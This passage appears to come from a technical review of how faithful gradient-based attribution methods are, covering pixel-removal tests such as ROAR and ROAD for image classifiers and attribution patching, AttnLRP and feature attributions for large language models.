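A photograph with thousands of pixels replaced by grey is unlike anything in a classifier's training data. The output may fall because the removed pixels contained evidence for the class, or because the network is unreliable on such unfamiliar images.

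Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal images fell from 76.7 per cent to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on the altered images reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, but the original network could not use it.

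This confusion matters more because it may affect some explanations more than others. One explanation may lead the test to remove scattered pixels and another a compact block, and one of these patterns may be less like the network's training data than the other.

### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image. They then replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour and train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting. If the explanation method found the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly.

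The table shows test accuracy after 90 per cent of the pixels are removed. Birdsnap contains photographs of birds, and Food 101 contains photographs of dishes. Lower accuracy means a better ranking of the pixels by importance.

| Ranking used to remove pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
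| Gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better, although they also start from gradients, which they compute at noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

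Part of the gradient's poor result comes from its signs. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed scores, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient counted as one of the least important. After they squared the scores, the three basic methods did slightly better than random. The poor result is therefore weaker evidence against the many saliency maps that show absolute values.

### A retrained model is a different model

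ROAR measures how much a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, but the explanation describes the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may contain the same information. Suppose two features are always equal and the original model uses only the first. A correct explanation ranks the first feature highest, but a new model trained without it can use the second and lose no accuracy. The DiffROAR measure of Shah and colleagues has the same weakness.

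Hooker and colleagues' artificial example in support of retraining also shows the difference between the two models. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the class, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features using what they regarded as the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until they began removing the informative features.

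They take this as a failure of the test without retraining. But all 16 features share a large noise term, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative ones to cancel it. For example, if $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, where $z$ determines the class and $\eta$ is noise, the model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly. The model depends on $x_2$ even though $x_2$ alone carries no information about the class. In the data with 16 features, a retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features. ROAR therefore correctly identifies which features are informative, and the test without retraining correctly shows that the original model relied on the others.

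### The shape of the mask can reveal the class

After Hooker and colleagues removed the 90 per cent of pixels that ordinary SmoothGrad ranked highest in Birdsnap photographs, new networks still reached 65.0 per cent accuracy, suspiciously close to the accuracy on intact photographs.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies a likely reason. In a task where the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right, for example, a good explanation highlights the object, and the test removes it. This leaves a hole where the object was, and a retrained network can learn to predict the class from the hole's position. The hole reveals the class more clearly when the explanation is better.

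To measure this leak, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, which mark the pixels an explanation would remove but contain no pixel values. With masks from integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, accuracy reached almost 80 per cent, compared with 85 per cent on the full images.

They describe the problem with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. With $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask and $x'$ for the altered image,

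$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left-hand side limits how well a retrained network can do. The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is the information the remaining pixels give about the class when the mask is already known. The second is the information the mask gives by itself. The last is the information the mask would add to the altered image. If a fixed colour marks every removed pixel, the whole mask can be read from the image, so the last term is zero and does not offset the class information leaked by the mask.

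Their remedy, called ROAD, makes the removed pixels hard to identify. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the averages.

Rong and colleagues compared the rankings of eight explanation methods under different versions of the test. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

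| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Noisy averages |
|---|---|---|
| Removing most or least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Removing most or least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now made little difference to the rankings, they concluded that it was unnecessary. Skipping it cut the time to evaluate one method from more than an hour to 33 seconds. The change also reversed some rankings. Among four variants of integrated gradients, the one with SmoothGrad went from worst to best in the test that removed the most important pixels first.

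Greater agreement does not prove that the new rankings are right, because all versions of a test can share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that altering finished attribution maps without using the model or the data often improved their ROAR scores, even though such changes cannot add information about the model. The paper attributes this to a bias toward blurry masks and finds the same pattern in ROAD. This bias makes sense for photographs, where removing scattered pixels takes away little information. It may also explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects.

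### Do the tests agree with each other?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed methods that psychologists use to check whether examiners and tests give consistent results. They made saliency maps for a CIFAR-10 classifier's predictions on 10,000 images, using four explanation methods and an edge detector, which ignores the model. They scored the maps by removing up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least important.

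Gradient times input ranked first when the test replaced the most important pixels with the average colour, but last when it replaced the least important ones. The edge detector was among the best in the second version. It gives low scores to large plain areas such as sky, and painting over those removes little that a classifier needs. A method can therefore do well on this version without any information about the model.

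They also tested whether each measure ranked the methods in the same order on every image. Their statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 if the order is always the same and 0 if it is random, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48. Without the edge detector it was 0.37, and replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average lowered it to 0.13.

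Agreement across images may be low because different methods really are more faithful on different images, rather than because the measure is flawed. Either way, low agreement makes a method's average score a poor guide to whether its map of a given image is faithful. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one model and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general estimate.

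Different measures also scored individual maps inconsistently. For gradient times input, scores from removing the most important pixels had a correlation of 0.53 with scores from removing the least important, and only 0.11 with a measure that changes one pixel at a time. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, treat choosing a reliable measure as a research problem and offer a tool for it, MetaQuantus. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of the checks by Tomsett and colleagues, and notes that a valid measure must be reliable. A reliable measure may still be invalid, since one that always gave the blurriest map the best score would be perfectly consistent.

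Rankings also still depend on what replaces the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* describes an experiment on this and proposes another measure in response.

### Searching for the best-scoring regions

If a faithful explanation is one that scores well on deletion and insertion, a researcher can skip gradients and search for the ranking with the best score. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, do this with regions instead of single pixels. A greedy search divides the image into regions (50 in their classification experiments), tries each one, keeps the best, and repeats with those that remain. It scores a set of regions $S$ by

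$$F(S) = f(S) + 1 - f(U \setminus S),$$

where $U$ is the whole image and $f(S)$ is the output when only the regions in $S$ are visible. A set scores well if it is enough to produce the prediction and if removing it destroys the prediction.

With 50 regions, the search tries $50 + 49 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}275$ sets and runs the model twice for each, or 2,550 times. PhaseWin saves time by not retesting every region at every step. After each full scan, it keeps the best region, closely compares the regions whose effect is nearly as large, and postpones or discards the rest.

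Earlier work justified greedy search by assuming diminishing returns, meaning that a region adds less the more regions are already visible. Greedy search would then reach at least about 63 per cent of the best possible score. Gu and colleagues prove that this justification fails for $F$. The gain from adding region $i$ to an empty set is

$$F(\{i\}) - F(\varnothing) = f(\{i\}) - f(\varnothing) + f(U) - f(U \setminus \{i\}),$$

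and the gain from adding it last is exactly the same. If gains can never rise and the first equals the last, they must be constant, so the regions cannot interact at all. Gu and colleagues replace the old guarantee with one that rests on other assumptions about how evidence accumulates.

The table shows their results for CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained on images and captions, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. The last measure, $\mu$-fidelity, is a correlation between scores and output changes, similar to the one Ancona and colleagues used.

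| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | $\mu$-fidelity (higher is better) | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.188 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.421 | 0.501 | 0.189 | – |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 0.151 | 5,000 |
| HSIC | 0.676 | 0.262 | 0.160 | 1,536 |
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 0.174 | 1,736 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.172 | 872 |

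PhaseWin kept 97 per cent of greedy search's insertion score with half the model runs. The gradient did so badly that reversing its ranking would have raised its insertion score from 0.440 to 0.478, if both tests used the same replacement value. Yet the gradient and integrated gradients had the highest $\mu$-fidelity by small margins, but on a convolutional version of CLIP, greedy search scored slightly higher than the gradient on this measure.

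Møller and colleagues instead train a second network to produce the ranking, so that explaining a new image takes no search. During training, they keep a random number of top-ranked pixels and reward the second network if the model's output stays close to its original value. They also show that a single ranking can be best at every size only if the best set of two features contains the best single feature, the best set of three contains that pair, and so on. The function $0.4\,x_1 + 0.6\,x_2 x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ breaks this condition, because the best single feature is $x_1$ but the best pair is $x_2$ and $x_3$.

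### What does a score mean once an explanation is optimised for it?

A high insertion score after such a search shows that the chosen regions can produce the prediction on their own, but the model may have used them differently when given the whole image.

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised the insertion curve with a method called EQO. It had the highest insertion scores on the convolutional networks they tested, but its maps were noisy and fragmented. It could also make a network predict the target class from an entirely black image.

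They then checked whether the partial images and the whole image led to the prediction through the same parts of the network. For each whole image, they switched off channels in a late layer one at a time, choosing whichever lowered the predicted probability most, until the probability had halved. They repeated the insertion test with those channels off. EQO kept about 79 to 82 per cent of its score, so its partial images must have produced the prediction largely through other channels.

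We should expect some of this difference for any explanation, because the researchers chose the channels to do the most damage to the whole image. Their modified version provides better evidence. It blocks changes that push the network's internal values away from those for the whole image, and its score depended much more on the original channels.

Gu and colleagues' results for photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified suggest a similar gap between partial and whole images. They searched each photograph for regions that supported the correct class. Along the greedy ranking, the probability of that class peaked at 0.74 on average, although it must have been below one half on the whole photograph. A map of these regions can show a developer which parts of the photograph would have led to the right answer, but not how those parts affected the model's wrong prediction.

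Researchers can also raise a score by training the model instead of optimising the explanation. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) trains the model so that its explanations do well on insertion and deletion. Some methods also pass a test by construction. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers sometimes measure faithfulness by completeness, which integrated gradients satisfies for any model.

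Tests that played no part in the optimisation are more informative. Møller and colleagues report that their explanations also have low average-sensitivity and pass the test of scrambling the model's weights. These results make it less likely that the method merely exploits the insertion test, but neither shows that the model reaches its prediction in the same way from the partial images as from the whole image.

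## Are gradient attributions faithful in large language models?

A large language model processes a prompt as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a logit to every token that could come next. Gradients can score the tokens in the prompt or parts inside the network, such as a neuron or an attention head, which carries information from one token's position to another's. Researchers can check the score of an internal part directly by changing that part and rerunning the model.

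### Gradients for words

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the output has derivatives with respect to those numbers. It has none with respect to the words themselves, because words cannot change by small amounts. For example, no word is one per cent of the way from "Spain" to "China". Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) note in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that two inputs can be blended as embeddings but not as strings of text.

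To get one score per token, researchers often use gradient times input with a baseline. If $z_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $z_t'$ the embedding of the token that stands in for its absence, the score is

$$(z_t - z_t') \cdot \nabla_{z_t} f.$$

The dot product adds up the contributions of all the numbers in the embedding. But the gradient still describes the effect of tiny changes to the embedding, which produce vectors that don't correspond to any word, while users usually want to know what would happen if the word were different or missing.

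### Attribution patching

Activation patching is the direct test of whether an internal part of a model matters for its answer. For example, a researcher runs the model on the prompts "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:" and stores the internal values, then reruns the Barcelona prompt with one part's value replaced by its value from the Beijing prompt. If "Spain" becomes much less likely, that part matters for that answer.

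Each swap requires a separate run of the model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron values for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

Attribution patching estimates all the swaps at once. Let $a$ be a part's value on the first prompt, $a'$ its value on the second, and $\delta = a' - a$. Let $M(a)$ be the output score, with everything downstream of the part recomputed. The true effect of the swap and its first-order Taylor estimate are

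$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta.$$

Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give $\delta$ for every part, and one backward pass gives every gradient. These three passes replace thousands or even billions of swaps. The error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$ plus smaller terms, where $H$ is the Hessian, so the estimate is good when curvature is low or the two values are close.

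### How a large effect can look small

Attention is one place where curvature is high. At each position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot products of queries with keys to get attention scores, applies a softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values.

Suppose a head gives two tokens attention scores of 8 and 0, and the model's output is 3 times the weight on the first token, which is 0.9997. Swapping in the key from the other prompt lowers the first score to 0, so the weight falls to 0.5 and the output falls by 1.50. But the softmax is saturated at the starting point, where its slope is 0.000335, so the gradient estimate of the change is $3 \times 0.000335 \times (-8) = -0.008$, less than a hundredth of the true change.

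Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights with the swapped query or key and using the gradient only from the weights onwards. In the example, this gives $3 \times (0.5 - 0.9997) = -1.50$, which is exact because the rest of the model is linear. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

Estimates can also fail when effects cancel. Suppose a part of the model raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, making it $-0.99$, the estimated total is 0.01, so a 10 per cent error in one path produces a 90 per cent error in the total.

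To reduce cancellation, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a model with 24 layers, the estimate is 1.00 when they block the layer that carries the indirect effect, 0 when they block the part's own layer, and 0.01 when they block any of the other 22. They divide the sum by 23 rather than 24 because the part's own layer contributes nothing, and the result is 0.053. That is still too low, but it is five times the original estimate and perhaps enough for a researcher to notice the part. The method needs an extra backward pass for every layer. It helped less when they averaged over many pairs of prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair.

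### How closely did the estimates match real swaps?

Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used attribution patching to rank the parts of each model, then actually swapped the highest-ranked parts to measure their effects. This method found the most important parts with less computation than the other approximations they tried, and the attention repair removed many of the remaining misses. Overestimates did little harm because the swaps exposed them, but underestimates are worse because parts with low scores are never checked.

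Hanna and colleagues instead scored the connections between parts. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 32,491 of them. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over five blends of the two prompts' embeddings, much as integrated gradients does. On all six of their tasks, its scores correlated above 0.8 with the results of real swaps, higher than plain attribution patching. However, its total estimation error was not consistently lower, because the improvement was mostly in the few dozen most important connections.

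They also kept only the highest-scoring connections, replaced the values on the rest with those from the second prompt, and checked whether the model still did the task. When the task was to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, the connections picked by plain attribution patching failed completely until 1,000 were kept. EAP-IG did much better. But when the task was to work out who receives a gift in a sentence about two people, both gradient methods levelled off at about 60 per cent of the model's normal performance, while connections chosen by actually swapping values quickly passed 80 per cent.

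### Larger models and better repairs

The errors remain large in newer models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares estimates with real swaps on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five parts with the largest real effects, the average error was 7 to 69 per cent of the range of real effects, depending on the model and task.

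Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network downstream of a component was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and almost uncorrelated with it. Researchers had often blamed attribution patching's errors on local nonlinearities, such as a neuron's own activation function, but correcting for local curvature alone made the estimates far worse. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) had already ruled out another suspected cause in GPT-2 small: layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. Removing it did not make attribution patching more accurate.

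Zhang and Wang therefore add the missing term $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$, which one more backward pass computes for the whole network. For large swaps, they split the path from $a$ to $a'$ into several steps and apply the correction at each step. In the saturated softmax, a single correction changes the estimate only from $-0.008$ to $-0.04$, because the curvature at the starting point is also tiny. Five steps give $-1.43$, close to the true value of $-1.50$.

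The table lists their errors in per cent. "Recipient" is the gift task, "years" requires an end year later than the start year, and "facts" requires factual completions.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, recipient | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
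| Pythia-410M, recipient | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works well on two of the tasks but barely helps on facts. Integrated gradients between the two values should give the exact effect with enough steps, but ten steps still left an error of 41 per cent for facts on Gemma-2-2B. Either ten steps are far too few in this case, or part of the error does not come from curvature.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the fact that the estimation errors for many neurons have the same sign on a single prompt. They make real swaps on a small representative sample of neurons, find the median error, and add it to every estimate they have not checked. They use the remaining swaps on the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 real swaps per layer, this lowered the average error on Qwen3-32B by 14 to 18 per cent, compared with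 using the same time to swap only the neurons with the largest estimates.

The median error has to come from a representative sample. When it came from the largest estimates instead, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned on earlier prompts were also unreliable. For attention heads, they cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on facts but raised it by 52 per cent on the recipient task in Qwen2.5-7B.

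Estimates that closely match real effects on one model may not match them on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examined two models that control robots from images and written instructions. On GR00T N1.7, the estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the effects of real swaps. On π0.5, one type of change to the instruction had the largest positive estimated effect, but its real effect was negative.

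### Changing the backward pass: AttnLRP

For scoring tokens, a leading alternative to the plain gradient is AttnLRP, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, developed by extending layer-wise relevance propagation to attention. Researchers call the score it passes back "relevance", and each type of operation has its own rule:

- *Linear layers:* each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution, the weight times the input. The layer's constant term absorbs some, so the token scores need not add up to the output.
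- *Activation functions:* all the relevance passes through unchanged. Where the function is flat, a gradient would block the signal.
- *Products,* such as attention weights times values: each factor receives half. Gradient times input would give each factor the full amount and so count the product twice.
- *Softmax:* with inputs $x_i$, outputs $s_i$ and incoming relevance $R_i$, input $i$ receives $x_i\,(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j)$.

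AttnLRP's softmax rule is the same as gradient times input for that operation, so it does not fix saturation. In the example with attention scores of 8 and 0, the output of 3 splits into 1.5 for the value and 1.5 for the attention weight, but only 0.004 of the attention weight's 1.5 reaches the attention score. The attended token still gets credit through its value, but AttnLRP largely fails to show why the head attended to that token.

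*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the product rule can give different scores for the same function, depending on the order of multiplication. For $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, the output is 24. A network that starts by multiplying $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives scores of $(6, 6, 12)$, while one that starts with $x_2$ and $x_3$ gives $(12, 6, 6)$. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each input a score of 8 in either order.

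They also compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an older variant that treats attention weights as fixed and passes relevance only through the values. On BERT, CP-LRP's scores better matched the effect of removing one word at a time, although AttnLRP had done better on insertion and deletion tests. Removing single words is only one choice of perturbation, so this result does not show that CP-LRP is more faithful in general. *Revisiting LRP* raises a separate objection, that these methods ignore how transformers encode each token's position.

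Achtibat and colleagues saw strong noise in the attributions of vision transformers but no visible noise in those of language models, so they left out their noise-reducing rule for language models. Shattered gradients may therefore be less of a problem in language models than in image models, though visible noise is a rough guide.

### Sixty wrong answers

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used AttnLRP to investigate why small Qwen3 models got benchmark questions wrong. They found the first wrong token in each answer and a token that would have led toward a correct answer instead, then explained the difference between the two tokens' logits. Using the difference cancels any effect that raises both logits equally.

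In April 2026, they compared three methods on 60 of these failures from tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks with tools. They masked the highest-scoring prompt tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Failures changed | Share of total score on top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% | 52% |
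| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% | 51% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% | 44% |

Both relevance methods found influential tokens faster than the gradient did, and they differed little from each other. Tan and colleagues call the third column the "fix rate", but a case counted as fixed once the model stopped preferring the wrong token, even if it then preferred another wrong one. The test did not include a random ranking, so we don't know how many tokens one would have to mask when choosing at random. The baseline was the plain gradient rather than integrated gradients, so the comparison does not show that the new backward rules beat the better gradient methods.

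Tan and colleagues kept only unusually clear cases, the failures that changing a single token would have repaired. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained even in this subset, which made up 17 to 41 per cent of failures, depending on the benchmark.

An example from Tan and colleagues shows how easily plausibility can influence comparisons of attribution methods. A model was told to write a Japanese travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, and it used a comma. The gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while AttnLRP gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas". Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the gradient is less faithful. But the model had not followed the instruction about commas, so a faithful explanation might well give that instruction little weight, which makes this example weaker evidence than the masking results.

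### Learned features: size without direction?

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) tested whether attribution scores identify the features that influence GPT-2 small.

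They trained simple classifiers to predict from the features whether a film review was positive, and explained the classifiers with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. They then raised each of 116 features inside GPT-2 itself and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives rank correlations between the attribution scores and these changes.

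| Classifier | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times input (identical) | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | Classifier's weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Small neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Small neural network | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The attribution scores tracked the size of the effects weakly to moderately and their direction hardly at all. On the neural network, the three methods agreed with one another (0.42 to 0.80) much better than with the interventions, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right.

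The results are weaker evidence against gradient attributions than they seem, because the scores explained a classifier while the interventions changed GPT-2. A perfectly faithful explanation of the classifier could still fail this test if GPT-2 used the features differently.

How Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the scores may also explain much of the failure on direction. For the linear classifier, a feature's average score is its weight times the gap between its average activity in the explained reviews and in the background reviews. Both sets come from the same collection, so the gap is close to zero and its sign is largely due to chance. A feature with a weight of 2 that averages 0.50 in the explained reviews and 0.52 in the background reviews gets a score of $-0.04$, although raising it increases the classifier's output. The classifier's weights, which are its gradient and give effects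 per unit, did track direction.

Scores for individual sentences also captured direction better than averaged scores did. For the linear classifier, the correlation among features active in the sentence was 0.14 with sentence-level scores and $-0.31$ with averaged scores.

### Do the scores survive small edits to the text?

There is less evidence on whether gradient attributions are faithful in large language models than in image models. When a prompt was paraphrased, the RISE method for language models still ranked most of the same parts of the prompt highest. For attributions to a model's internal components, Zhang and Wang cite work by Méloux and colleagues, which found that EAP-IG's results were unstable when prompts and settings changed.

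Tan and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and, on 12 failures, replaced the correct token in the logit difference with three other plausible tokens. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. A user who picks a slightly different comparison would therefore see mostly the same explanation.

Xie and Al-Moubayed made edits that should change the explanation. When they added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, the scores were fairly good at identifying the features whose activity had changed, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79. When they deleted the one word that carried the opinion, the area was 0.52, or about chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another reason may be that the deleted word's features are no longer active, which leaves little to score. Putting the word back and comparing the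 outputs would be a better way to find the effect of a missing word.

### Gradients as a screening tool

Researchers now rely largely on real swaps for evidence about a model's internal parts, and use gradients to choose which swaps to make. Kramár and colleagues proposed attribution patching as a filter before real swaps. *Weight Patching* (2026), which swaps a model's weights rather than its activity, also describes its gradient approximation as a screening step. The approximation scores attention heads in a few seconds, while exact swaps take hundreds or thousands of seconds.

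A screen is useful only if it rarely misses important effects. Zhang and Wang flag an estimate as suspect when the size of the second-order term, divided by the size of the first-order estimate, exceeds a suggested limit of 0.3. The saturated softmax scores 4. On Pythia-410M, that limit caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that bad. Kramár and colleagues check for misses by swapping random groups of untested parts. If the swaps have little effect, the check gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the screen could have missed.

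Real swaps also have limits. Their results depend on the second prompt, and swapping one part at a time can miss two parts that do the same job, as occlusion does with duplicate features. Hanna and colleagues found that connections chosen by real swaps did not always reproduce the model's behaviour best. When the task was to name an object's category, those chosen by a version of EAP-IG did better, though the researchers warn that this version may have left out connections that work against the right answer.

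The role of token attributions has changed less. Tan and colleagues still read causes of failure directly from maps of token scores, and used masking mainly to compare methods. Their prompts for multi-step tasks averaged about 12,000 tokens, so masking every token separately would take about 12,000 runs per failure. Masking only the two or three highest-scoring tokens would take a few runs and show whether the error depended on them.
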